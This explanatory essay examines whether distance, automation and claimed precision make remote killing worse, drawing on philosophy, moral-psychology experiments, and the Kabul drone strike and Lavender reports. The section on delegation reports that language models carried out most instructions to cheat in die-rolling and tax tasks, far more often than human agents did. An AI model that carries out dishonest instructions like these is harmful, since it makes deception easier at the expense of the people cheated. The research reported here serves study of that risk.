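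His point about surrender is harder to dismiss, because somebody has to be close enough to take the prisoner. A crew in Nevada could see a man raise his hands and hold fire, but it could not detain him, and he might rejoin his unit an hour later. Governments may even welcome being unable to take prisoners. McMahan says that the Obama administration liked remote weapons partly because they could not leave it with detainees, who had become a political liability. In 2013 the White House published standards that allowed lethal strikes on terrorists outside war zones only if capture was not feasible. Van der Linden says the administration mostly ignored these standards, but even a government that followed them could make capture infeasible by sending nobody to the area.

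This complaint does concern distance, but the distance of the whole force, not only of the person who fires. In Mali, French commandos on the ground could in principle have taken prisoners, wherever the drone crew was.

### A lower threshold for using force

The objections so far concern how a killing is done. The casualty argument, which Di Nucci criticised, is that governments may use force more often, even where it is unjustified, if remote weapons spare them the losses that voters dislike.

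Van der Linden's main example is NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, which required no ground troops. He thinks this is partly why President Obama announced the intervention instead of seeking approval from Congress and the public. He also points to the American campaign in the tribal areas of Pakistan, which peaked in 2010 with 128 strikes that killed between 755 and 1,108 people, including 89 to 197 civilians. The administration carried out the campaign largely in secret and, in van der Linden's view, against a threat too small to justify war.

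Neither example isolates the effect of distance. Aircraft with pilots on board can also keep ground troops out of a war, and the Kosovo campaign had already shown that governments value this. Van der Linden borrows the term "alienated war" from the philosopher Cheyney Ryan for wars that no longer require sacrifice or commitment from the public. The causes he lists include volunteer armies and private military contractors as well as cruise missiles and drones. A contractor's death may cause little protest at home even if it happens in fighting at close range. All of these causes make war politically easier, and immunity from harm is only one way to do that.

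Financial cost also matters, and a drone can be cheap without being operated from far away. Enemark describes how, in 2016, members of Islamic State adapted short-range commercial drones to drop grenades in Syria and Iraq. Statman sees low cost as an advantage because it leaves states more money for things like education. He adds that a few drone strikes might persuade an enemy to back down and so prevent a larger war.

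Statman's strongest reply is that a state without drones would use tanks, helicopters or other less precise weapons, which would almost certainly kill more civilians. This is plausible when troops are already under fire, as the French commandos were. But Olsthoorn observes that states also use drones where they would not consider sending crewed aircraft, such as for targeted killings in countries with which they are not at war. Without drones, they might not attack at all in such cases, and fewer civilians would die.

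Some invented numbers illustrate how the two claims interact. Suppose an operation with older weapons kills ten civilians on average and the same operation with drones kills four. A state that would have carried out ten operations with the older weapons would have killed 100 civilians. With drones it kills 40 if it still carries out ten, but 120 if the greater ease leads it to carry out thirty. The break-even point is 25 operations, or 10/4 times the original number. Statman could be right about every single operation and the critics could still be right about the total. (The sum leaves out any good the extra operations do, and any larger wars they prevent.)

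Nobody has the figures for a real calculation. Williams notes that the United States had not released its own data on strikes and that nobody can rerun a campaign with different weapons to compare the results.

Drones remove other risks besides casualties. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and nine other people near Baghdad's airport. Enemark points out that the killers did not have to leave the United States, so they ran no immediate risk of being discovered, captured or questioned by a foreign government. Distance helps here, since agents who shot Soleimani from a nearby roof would have had to escape. But a state could get much the same benefit from deniable local gunmen. *Putting Lethal Force on the Table (2016)* likewise attributes the legal importance of drones to the covert war they have made possible, and to strikes on fighters who are almost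 indistinguishable from the civilians around them, rather than to remote control or the absence of risk.

### What a distant attacker can see and know

Soldiers need to know whom they are about to harm. Distance makes it harder to see and hear, so distant attackers should make more mistakes. Unguided long-range fire fits this argument. In 1918 German guns shelled Paris from 121 kilometres away, and their crews could not see the people they hit.

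A good camera can reverse the effect of distance. Jeangène Vilmer quotes an interview in which a French Mirage jet pilot said that people on the ground are only little black dots to him. A drone crew, though farther away, may watch the same people for days. Its members also search the area, decide who looks suspicious, follow that person and inspect the damage afterwards, whereas a jet pilot often only receives a target and bombs it. Whether seeing so much makes crews more careful is a separate empirical question.

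Some information is still hard to get from far away. Hall quotes a later preface in which Walzer says that successful air attacks depend on information from the ground, which is dangerous to collect. Walzer also says that attackers have too often relied on informants pursuing private vendettas. A crew with excellent pictures can still kill the wrong man if an informant lied about who he was.

French crews told Jeangène Vilmer that living in the region helped them tell suspicious activity from ordinary life on the screen. They could rarely leave their base, but they learned about family life, marriage and cooking from conversations with local people. The four members of a French crew also sit in the same cockpit, where they can challenge each other, while American crews work from three different places, sometimes on different continents. These are the crews' own opinions of their system, and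 Jeangène Vilmer doesn't compare error rates. A crew could share a cockpit anywhere. Local knowledge is more closely tied to place, although a distant crew could get some of it from advisers who know the area.

Distance also causes delay. Enemark says that satellite signals between a drone and a faraway controller can take several seconds, which is why the United States has crews near the runway handle take-offs and landings. A child can run a long way in that time, so a distant crew may be looking at an outdated image of the street.

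### Which objections concern distance

The table applies each objection to the hidden sniper and to distant gunners who cannot see what they hit and are under return fire.

| Objection | Safe sniper nearby | Distant gunners under fire | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing requires mutual risk | Applies | Does not apply | Immunity |
| Attackers shift risk onto civilians | Only if the sniper's safety costs civilians theirs | Applies if they fire blind to stay safer | Immunity at civilians' expense |
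| The target is singled out but cannot respond | Applies | Does not apply | One-sidedness |
| Nobody can accept a surrender | Usually does not apply | Applies unless other troops are near | Distance of the whole force |
| Force becomes too easy to use | Applies if such attacks cost little | Weak, because gunners die | Cheapness, mainly political |
| The attacker knows too little | Usually does not apply | Applies | Missing information, often because of distance |

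Only the objections about surrender and missing information depend much on distance itself. Both are tendency objections, and troops on the ground, better sensors or local contacts can weaken them. None of the six objections gives a reason to think that distance is wrong when all else is equal.

Van der Linden similarly argues that remote-control killing might not be inherently wrong, partly because firing a cruise missile from a ship is just as distant, safe and one-sided as a drone strike, yet people generally find it less disturbing. He attributes the difference to the drone's long surveillance of its victim. He still wants a treaty banning all armed drones because he expects their spread to make war more frequent and more global.

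## What experiments show about distance and delegation

Psychologists have tested contrast cases on thousands of people, changing one feature of a killing or a lie and measuring the effect. In some experiments, people judge whether an act is acceptable, which bears on the view that distance is wrong in itself. In others, researchers count how many insects people kill or how often they cheat. These results bear on tendency and facilitation objections, such as the worry that remote weapons make force too easy to use, although an undergraduate's decision to kill ladybugs is very different from a government's decision to go to war.

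### Judgments about near and distant killing

Most of the experiments on judgment use the footbridge dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five railway workmen. A bystander can save them only by sending another workman off a footbridge into its path, where his body will stop the trolley. Most people reject this, though most accept diverting a trolley onto a side track where it kills one person instead of five. Pushing a man differs from throwing a railway switch in many ways. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested three of these differences in *Pushing moral buttons*, using four versions of the footbridge story.

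| How Joe drops the workman | Joe is near | Joe touches him | Joe's muscles move him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes with his hands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pushes with a pole | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside the workman | Yes | No | No |
| Opens a trapdoor with a remote switch | No | No | No |

Each row differs from the one above it in one respect. Each participant read one version and rated Joe's act on a nine-point scale. Moving the switch away from the workman made almost no difference to the ratings. If distance had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 74 percent of the time (p = 0.74). Touch made no significant difference either. But people rated using the pole as less acceptable than using the nearby switch, by 0.40 standard deviations (p = 0.006). Greene and colleagues attribute this difference to "personal force", meaning that the agent's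 own muscles produce the force that hits the victim.

This is close to the comparison between the two soldiers behind armoured glass, and the result counts against the view that distance matters. But the evidence is weaker than p = 0.74 may suggest. Only 82 people read the remote version and 160 the version with the nearby switch. A rough calculation suggests that an experiment of this size would more often than not miss a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Also, the Joe in the remote version is still a bystander to the same accident and understands what is happening and to whom. He may well be within sight of the man he kills, in which case his act isn't remote.

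The role of muscular force in moral judgment gives critics of drones little support. A gun kills with the force of an explosion, so by Greene and colleagues' definition a soldier who shoots someone across a room uses no more personal force than a drone pilot. A soldier who stabs someone with a bayonet does use personal force. If people recoil from stabbing and not from pressing buttons, that may explain why hand-to-hand killing seems especially terrible, but it gives no reason to prefer a rifle to a drone.

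The same researchers also sorted 19 dilemmas from an earlier study by whether the harm was a means to the good result or only a side effect, and by whether the agent used muscular force. The two factors interacted in that study's ratings, which ran from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

| | Harm is a side effect | Harm is a means |
|---|---|---|
| **No muscular force** | 4.25 | 3.58 |
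| **Muscular force** | 4.53 | 2.92 |

Muscular force lowered the rating by 0.66 when the harm was a means. The rating rose by 0.28 when the harm was a side effect, but that rise could easily be due to chance. The interaction is the difference between these two changes, −0.66 − 0.28 = −0.94. Only three of the 19 dilemmas are in the bottom right cell, but an experiment with new participants and different stories gave the same pattern.

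Someone who had tested muscular force only in cases where the harm was a side effect would have concluded that force doesn't matter. Kagan warned that contrast cases can mislead in this way, and people's judgments, at least, fit his warning. The warning also applies to the result about distance. Joe uses his victim as a means in all four footbridge versions, because the workman's body stops the trolley. Bystanders' deaths in an air strike are usually a side effect, and the experiment didn't test whether distance affects how people judge such deaths.

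In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated much of this work with 27,502 people in 45 countries. People in all three groups of countries (Eastern, Southern and Western) rated using the pole as worse than using the nearby switch. The evidence that force matters more when the harm is intended was strong in Western countries, mixed in Southern ones and inconclusive in Eastern ones. The main analysis excluded 81 percent of participants, many because they already knew dilemmas like these, but the effect of force remained when the researchers included everyone.

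Bago and colleagues did not use the version with the remote switch, so they did not retest distance. Their replication makes the finding about muscular force one of the better supported in moral psychology, but the finding about distance still depends on the 242 people who read about the two switches in 2009.

### A lever at different distances

A more recent Italian experiment found that distance does matter. Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano (2026), in *The closer you are, the more it hurts*, showed people interactive videos of the footbridge dilemma. In the first of two studies, 261 participants chose whether to kill one person to save five by pushing him, shooting him or pulling a lever that opened a trapdoor, as Kara-Yakoubian reports in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (2026). Participants were less willing to kill him when the method brought them closer. Since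 the method and the distance changed together, Greene's muscular force could again explain the result.

The second study removed this problem. Its 46 participants always acted by pulling a lever, and only the distance they saw between themselves and the victim changed. They were still more willing to sacrifice someone farther away, and they reported less guilt, shame and regret at greater distances.

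The two sets of results may be compatible. Alfeo and colleagues found that only large differences in perceived distance changed people's choices. The gap between a switch on a footbridge and a switch somewhere nearby may be too small to have an effect. If so, Greene and colleagues were right about their own cases, but we can infer little from those cases about a drone crew on another continent.

The studies also presented distance differently. Greene's participants read a paragraph with a diagram and learned the distance from a few words, while the Italian participants saw the victim from Joe's position, where a distant person looks small. Distance may affect people mainly by changing what they see. If so, a good enough camera would remove much of the effect, and drone crews often have very good cameras.

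Greene's participants also judged somebody else's act, whereas Alfeo's chose what to do. People's choices can differ from their judgments. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* describes an experiment on alcohol in which people were more willing to push the man in a virtual footbridge scene than to approve of pushing him in a written one, whether or not they had been drinking. Perhaps distance affects choices more than judgments.

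The participants in the Italian studies may simply have noticed what the researchers were testing. They went through several scenarios and estimated their distance from the victim after each one, which gave them good reason to think about distance. Greene's participants saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. A study of 46 people can also produce a positive result by chance. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since *Moral Judgment and Empathic/Deontological Guilt* (Migliore, D'Aurizio and Curcio, 2018) found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person for several when they were physically close to the potential victims.

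A larger experiment could settle much of this by testing several distances, up to thousands of miles, with the same lever and screen image, and showing each participant only one version. So far, there is some evidence that distance affects moral judgment, but very little that it does so independently of what people can see.

### Whether distance makes killing easier

An older line of research studies how people behave. In 1965 the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that people were less likely to obey orders to hurt someone when the victim was physically closer, as Petras, ten Oever and Jansma recount in *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* (2016). Researchers can't ask volunteers to kill people, but they can ask them to kill insects or lead them to believe they are doing so.

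Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist in California, chose ladybugs because people tend to find them cute or lucky. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the experiment, which he and his colleagues published in 2017. They told 317 students that they were testing an insect-grinding machine. Each student had ten ladybugs, had to kill at least two and could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it from another room and followed the results by video link. (The machine was a fake, and all the ladybugs survived.)

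Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer than remote students did. Half the remote students believed that the machine was in the same building and half that it was on the other side of the country, but this made no significant difference. Rutchick and his colleagues concluded that the effect came more from psychological remoteness than from physical distance. The result also suggests that being outside the room reduces reluctance to kill, but that being farther away may not reduce it more. If the same is true of killing people, moving a drone crew from Nevada to Niger would do little to restore their reluctance.

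But the remote students also watched through a screen, while the others saw the machine directly. A third group that sat beside the machine but saw it only on a monitor would have shown whether the screen or the distance was responsible. The soldiers behind armoured glass both watch a screen for this reason.

Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, repeated the experiment with Rutchick on the team. They analysed 205 students after dropping ten who hadn't believed the story. The remote students killed an average of 4.96 ladybugs beyond the compulsory two, compared with 4.37 for those in the same room, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The remote students felt less bad about the task, however. They scored 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling, compared with 5.91 for the others, a difference of 0.42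 standard deviations.

The 2017 study had found the reverse, a significant difference in killing but no significant difference in feeling. The effects ran in the same direction in both studies, and Katz and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect an effect of about 0.40 standard deviations. The difference they found in killing was 0.18, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.46. The new study therefore doesn't confirm that remoteness increases killing, but it also gives little reason to think that it doesn't. *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), a press release from Rutchick's university, CSUN, was too confident even as a claim about killing ladybugs.

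Katz and colleagues argue that remoteness increased killing indirectly, by reducing negative feeling. Remote students scored 0.85 points lower on negative feeling, and each point lower went with 0.71 more insects killed. Multiplying the two gives 0.6 insects, roughly the whole gap between the groups. This is suggestive, but the researchers could randomly assign only the students' rooms, not their feelings, and they measured the feelings after the killing was over. A student who dislikes insects will probably kill more of them and mind less in either room, so part of the link between feeling and killing may have nothing to do with distance.

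They also looked for why remoteness made a difference. Remote students felt farther away, but they didn't report a less vivid experience, more attention to the big picture or a stronger belief in the machine's benefits. That counts against some popular explanations of why drone pilots might kill lightly, such as the idea that a screen makes death seem unreal, though a single questionnaire item about how real a ladybug's death felt is a crude test of that idea.

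Petras and colleagues used human targets in a video game and recorded brain activity. Fifteen participants had to shoot soldiers and spare civilians, who appeared either two metres in front of them or far below, as if seen from the air. Another fifteen saw the same figures but only had to spot the soldiers. Two early signals suggested that people were more alert when the targets were close, but only if their task was to shoot. The signal the researchers had expected to reveal moral conflict differed between near and far views in both groups, so the difference can't have been specific to shooting.

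The study's error rates are a minor result, but they may be its most useful one for the debate about drones, because counting mistakes tests the tendency objection more directly than counting kills does. The rates were below 4 percent for everyone, with no significant difference between near and far. Participants who were less aroused at a distance did not shoot more civilians. The task was easy, though, because the civilians wore jeans and the soldiers wore uniforms, and an experiment with harder targets might produce different results.

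### Stress among drone crews

If distance dulls people's reaction to killing, drone crews should suffer less than soldiers who kill at close range. Petras and colleagues cite a US Air Force study in which 4 percent of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder. Estimates for veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan ran from 12 to 17 percent. Katz and colleagues cite the same Air Force research as a sign that distance protects people, but they also cite conflicting work and studies of stresses peculiar to remote operators. They suggest that an operator who watches a target for a long time may get to know his family and routines and come to see him differently.

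The gap between 4 percent and 12 to 17 percent is large, but it's hard to attribute to distance. Soldiers in close combat may see friends die and expect to die themselves, while drone crews are almost entirely safe, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of safety. Comparing drone crews with intelligence analysts who watch the same video without firing, or with artillery crews who fire from far away without seeing their targets, would be more informative.

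Some drone operators plainly suffer, which rules out the strongest form of the video-game complaint, that killing by screen means nothing to those who do it. But rates of stress don't show how much care crews take. A low rate would not show that they kill carelessly, just as a surgeon who sleeps well after losing a patient may be callous or may know that she did everything she could. A high rate would not show that they take more care, since the distress comes after the strike and may do nothing for the people under it.

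### Handing the task to a machine

The best evidence on delegation comes from experiments on cheating. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die in private ten times and report the results. Reporting a six paid six cents and reporting a one paid one cent, so people could earn more by lying. Because the rolls were private, nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied.

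Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported their own die rolls. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. They could write explicit rules for what it should report for each number. They could choose a set of examples for it to learn from, some honest and some not. Or they could set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

| Who reports, and on what instructions | Participants who were honest |
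|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following explicit rules | About 75% |
| A machine trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | About 15% |

A second study, in which people could decline to delegate, gave nearly the same figures among those who did delegate. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. People who turn a dial towards profit can tell themselves that the rest was up to the machine, but they would have to face what they were doing if they wrote "if the die shows one, report six".

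Participants who wrote rules had to specify more than those who turned the dial, but they were no closer to the machine or to whoever lost the money, so distance played no part in the difference. The researchers hadn't predicted the drop from 95 to 75 percent that came with delegation itself. Vaguer instructions caused the much larger drop from 75 to 15 percent.

Autonomy and vagueness are closely related but not identical. A machine that follows a rule for every possible roll has no details left to decide, and neither does a cruise missile once an officer has typed in the coordinates. A machine given only a goal has to decide the details. If the result carries over to weapons, the danger is that a commander will give an instruction like "reduce enemy activity in this valley" because it spares him from naming anyone. But commanders can give vague orders to human subordinates too.

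Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both machines and humans. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than humans. In a later study about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and humans 85.0 percent, a statistically reliable but small difference. Whether the agent is a machine seems to matter far less to the person giving orders than how explicit the orders must be.

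Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95 percent of these instructions in the die-rolling task and 60 percent in the tax task. A blunt prohibition of the specific lie, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. The four models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

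These refusals are small-scale evidence for McMahan's point about governments that want to fight unjust wars. If machines refuse less often than the soldiers they replace, more wrongful orders will succeed even if no more are given. But this facilitation objection depends on the machines being obedient. If a machine reliably refused to fire on civilians, the same reasoning would favor using it.

### Changing distance and automation together

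A few studies come closer to combining the factors. In *How automation level influences moral decisions of humans collaborating with industrial robots*, Eich, Klichowicz and Bocklisch (2023) gave 222 people eight dilemmas set in a factory. In one, a robot malfunctions and heads for five colleagues, and the participant can stop it only by pushing a sixth into its path. The dilemmas differed in how closely the participant worked with the robot, from separate tasks in separate areas to joint work with physical contact. With closer collaboration, participants more often chose to sacrifice one person to save several.

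This result concerns a different distance from Alfeo's, so the two may not conflict even though they look opposite. Here the robot gets closer to the worker, while the victim may be within arm's reach throughout. The robot also becomes more autonomous as it gets closer, so the study can't separate the effects of closeness and autonomy. Participants answered only one dilemma for each combination, always in order of increasing collaboration, so the particular stories or practice could account for some of the difference. Eich and colleagues suggest that workers may adapt to the robot's way of reasoning or shift responsibility onto it, but they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

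*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison of how automation and lethality affect public opinion. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, of which three were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes, and three were lethal. In each set, the AI's role ranged from analysis to making suggestions to a human to acting alone.

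Support was lower for lethal uses in every country and tended to fall as automation increased. Removing the human from the decision reduced support more when the use was lethal. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular of the six in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

The six descriptions differ from one another in more than one way. Suggesting options for attack and recommending escape routes differ in purpose as well as lethality, since one is for harming people and the other for saving them. The question about autonomous killing also described a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more resistance. No question mentioned distance, so respondents who dislike autonomous weapons may have pictured them far away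 or nearby, and the survey doesn't show which.

Keeping a human in the decision may also achieve less than survey respondents hope. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had people in a simulation identify targets as enemies or civilians, hear a robot's opinion and then decide whether to kill each target. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their judgment in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell sharply. They had made up their own minds first, which many people who approve a machine's proposals don't get to do. Approval can evidently become nominal even when a person has their own view and the power to act on it.

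None of these studies varies both distance and autonomy. A direct test would describe the same strike in four ways, varying whether the people responsible are near or far and whether a person or a machine chooses the target, while holding the attackers' safety and the number of deaths constant. In a second version, participants could act in the scenario, and researchers would count the wrongful killings. Without such a test, there is no experimental evidence on whether remoteness and autonomy are worse together than apart.

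### From reactions to reasons

Even if Alfeo's result holds up and people everywhere are readier to sacrifice a stranger who is far away, the experiment doesn't show which of their two reactions, if either, is a mistake. Distance may make people forget what they are doing to the one, or closeness may make them too squeamish to save the five. Critics of remote weapons tend to assume the first, but they need an argument for it.

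Experiments can contribute to that argument by showing what a reaction depends on. Few people would say, after thinking about it, that a killing is worse because the killer's muscles supplied the force. Someone who learns that their objection to the pole depends on this can drop the objection or try to explain why muscles matter. They might argue that a person who can bring himself to push a man to his death has a worse character than one who can only press a switch. But that is a judgment about the killer, and it doesn't make one killing harder to justify than the other.

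Findings about conduct bear more directly on tendency objections, but only if they measure wrongdoing. A ladybug count measures willingness to kill, which is not always wrong. A drone crew that hesitates less may kill more civilians, or it may stop an attack in time. Supporting the objection requires evidence that it kills more civilians. Köbis and colleagues measured wrongdoing, since their participants lied for money. Their result is better evidence that delegation can make wrongdoing easier, though the stakes were a few cents.

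Opinion surveys are the weakest guide to what is right. In Jungherr and colleagues' data, the best predictor of support for a machine that kills without human intervention was a belief in the general benefits of AI. They measured this belief partly by asking whether AI would boost the economy and help political parties communicate with voters, and neither benefit is a reason to let a machine decide whom to kill. A democratic government may still have good reason to respect its citizens' dislike of autonomous weapons, whatever the dislike is based on.

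## Precision and the choice of target

Governments usually defend armed drones and AI targeting as precise. In 2011 Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, called drones "probably the most precise weapons in the history of warfare", as van der Linden records. The Israeli military similarly says that the Gospel, an AI system that helps it find targets in Gaza, identifies enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

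There is a good argument behind such claims. Suppose an army is justified in destroying a rocket launcher in a town and has two weapons that would do it. One would kill four people living nearby and the other would kill one. If the weapons are otherwise alike, the army should use the second, because nothing justifies the three extra deaths. A 1977 treaty on the law of war likewise requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Strawser's claim that commanders must spare their soldiers pointless risk has the same structure, with soldiers in place of bystanders.

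The argument is sound but narrow. It starts from the premise that a strike is justified, so it can't show that any particular strike is justified. It also compares two weapons used against the same target, so it doesn't cover cases where an army with the better weapon attacks more targets.

People who have a weapon that can spare bystanders won't necessarily use it that way. By the lowest estimates that van der Linden cites, civilians made up about 22 percent of the people American drones killed in Pakistan in 2009, 7 percent in 2012 and none in 2013. These estimates are rough, but even the full ranges for 2009 (14 to 45 percent) and 2013 (0 to 4 percent) don't overlap. The United States used broadly the same drones and missiles throughout, so most of the improvement probably came from changes in how people used them.

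We need a precise harm that is neither remote nor autonomous to test objections to precision. One example is a commando who walks into a café, recognises a man on her army's target list and shoots him with a pistol. She is across the table from him, she makes the decision herself, and the bullet hits nobody else. An objection that applies to her can't depend on distance or on a machine making the decision.

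### Accurate strikes on the wrong people

Lucy Suchman, who studies technology at Lancaster University, argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that when militaries claim accuracy, they systematically confuse what this report calls weapon accuracy with correct selection. A missile can reliably hit whatever someone designates as a target, but that is no evidence that the target was legitimate. Suchman also argues that no improvement in hitting targets can make up for uncertainty about who they are.

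*A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) compares precise strikes on wrongly chosen targets to a Swiss watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but is set three hours slow. Precision-guided weapons rose from 8 percent of the munitions the United States used in the 1991 Gulf War to 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the precision strikes meant to kill senior Iraqi leaders in 2003 failed and killed more than 100 civilians, and better guidance would not have helped if the leaders were somewhere else.

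Suchman finds a precedent in the 1980s dispute over American missile defence. Engineers could check whether a system met its specification, but this did not show whether the specification suited the conditions the system would face. A program meant to find a bomber by looking for a white saloon car may pass all its tests, finding every such car in the city, and still be useless if the bomber has switched to a motorbike.

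She also concludes that automated data analysis can only make American targeting worse. That doesn't follow from her distinction, because even if better aim doesn't improve the choice of target, software could check that choice too, for example by searching public records for a school at the target's address. Some of her evidence also concerns people rather than software. She cites Jon Lindsay, who served in a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province and found that its targeting process catered to the unit's preference for raids and kept producing targets at the expense of understanding the local population.

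Suchman makes a stronger case in a later essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*. She points out that neither the US Department of Defense nor its allies publish the details that outsiders would need to assess systems for predicting threats. Journalists have been able to check similar software used by police. The Markup, a news site, found that fewer than 1 percent of one predictive policing system's predictions matched reported crimes. That result may not apply to military software, but it is a reason not to take claims of accuracy on trust.

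The objection applies fully to the commando in the café. In 1973 Israeli agents in Lillehammer, Norway, mistook a Moroccan waiter, Ahmed Bouchikhi, for a Palestinian militant leader. They shot him dead with pistols at close range, hitting the man they were aiming at.

This is an objection to treating accurate fire as evidence that the target was well chosen. It doesn't count against precision in the full sense, which requires harming the right person, and a cruder weapon wouldn't have helped Bouchikhi. There may also be a tendency objection, that soldiers who trust their weapons grow careless about choosing targets. This is plausible, but showing it would require comparing how carefully units with more and less accurate weapons choose their targets.

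### Why a good detector can produce a bad list

Correct selection is especially hard when targets are rare. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. A detector catches 90 percent of the fighters and correctly clears 98 percent of everyone else. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fighters** | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
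| **Civilians** | 19,600 | 960,400 | 980,000 |
| **Total** | 37,600 | 962,400 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies most people correctly, flagging 90 percent of fighters and only 2 percent of civilians. But civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, so more than half of the people it flags are civilians. An army that killed everyone it flagged would kill 19,600 civilians, even if its weapons were perfectly accurate and harmed no bystanders.

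The detector would have to clear about 99.8 percent of civilians for nine in ten of the people it flags to be fighters. Another option is to re-examine all 37,600 flagged people with an equally good but fully independent method. This would keep 16,200 fighters and 392 civilians, so almost 98 percent of the final list would be fighters, but it would miss another 1,800 fighters.

The review needs to be independent because reviewers who look only at the data the detector used, or who assume that it is usually right, will tend to repeat its mistakes. Human informants who were right as often as this detector, and who reported on the whole population, would produce an equally bad list. But few organisations could screen a million people by hand, so software makes the problem more likely.

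### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a Toyota parked in the courtyard of a house. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the airport, and US forces expected another attack. They had watched the car for about eight hours and believed the driver was preparing a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military at first defended the strike, then admitted in September that it was a mistake.

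The weapon was accurate, since the missile hit the car. Its spread was limited in that the small missile did most of its damage within the courtyard. But children were in the courtyard, and nine people besides the driver died. How well a strike spares bystanders depends on who is nearby as well as on the size of the explosion.

People expecting a bomber mistook an aid worker's errands for preparations for an attack, and so chose the wrong target. The US Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that confirmation bias and poor communication had contributed to it, though he found no violation of law. He also found that surveillance video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch.

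People made every decision and had hours to make them, so neither autonomy nor nominal approval explains the mistake. Distance may have contributed, because someone on the street could perhaps have seen what Ahmadi was loading into his car. But a sniper across the road with the same briefing might well have killed him too. She would probably have spared the children, which is an advantage of a bullet over a missile.

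### Israel's reported use of Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza for assassination. His article, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarised their account for Fortune, which could not verify it.

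According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad members from photographs, phone data and social media connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At one point as many as 37,000 people were on the resulting list.

The reported accuracy was 90 percent, which could mean two things. If nine in ten people on the list were militants, it contained about 3,700 people who were not. If the system caught nine in ten militants, the figure tells us nothing about how many civilians it caught as well. The invented detector also catches 90 percent, and its list is mostly civilians. The officers probably meant that nine in ten of the people listed were militants, but anyone quoting the number should say which they mean. (The list's length is close to the 37,600 in the example, but that is no evidence of a similar error rate.)

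Longreads (2024) quotes a passage in which one officer said that checking each name took about "20 seconds", mostly to make sure that the target was male. If all the fighters in the invented example are men and half the wrongly flagged civilians are women, this check would remove 9,800 civilians and leave 9,800, so more than a third of the list would still be wrong. The check would also miss the mistakes one might most expect, such as a male rescue worker whom the system took for a militant. Meyer notes that the data used to train Lavender included some civil defence workers, who are not fighters.

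The reported choice of weapon was a separate failure. The officers said the military routinely used unguided bombs against low-ranking targets because it considered those targets unimportant. It also tended to bomb people at home. According to The Conversation, another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when targets returned home, often to their families. Some of the software also miscounted the other people in the building.

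The officers said that the military accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. If it made ten strikes on people from a list that was 90% correct, on average one strike would be aimed at the wrong man, while the limit would allow 150 to 200 bystander deaths. These figures are upper limits, and the real average may have been much lower. But if actual deaths came anywhere near them, selection errors caused a small part of the harm, and the people who set the limit and chose the bombs could have prevented many more deaths than a Lavender that made no errors.

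The Israeli military rejected much of this account. In a statement that Meyer quotes, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that it aims only at military targets and does not strike when it expects excessive harm to civilians. If its description of Lavender is right, Abraham's sources were wrong about how the military selected people. But Meyer reports no alternative figure for permitted deaths, and a military that thought 15 deaths were not excessive for a junior operative could make the same statement about proportionality.

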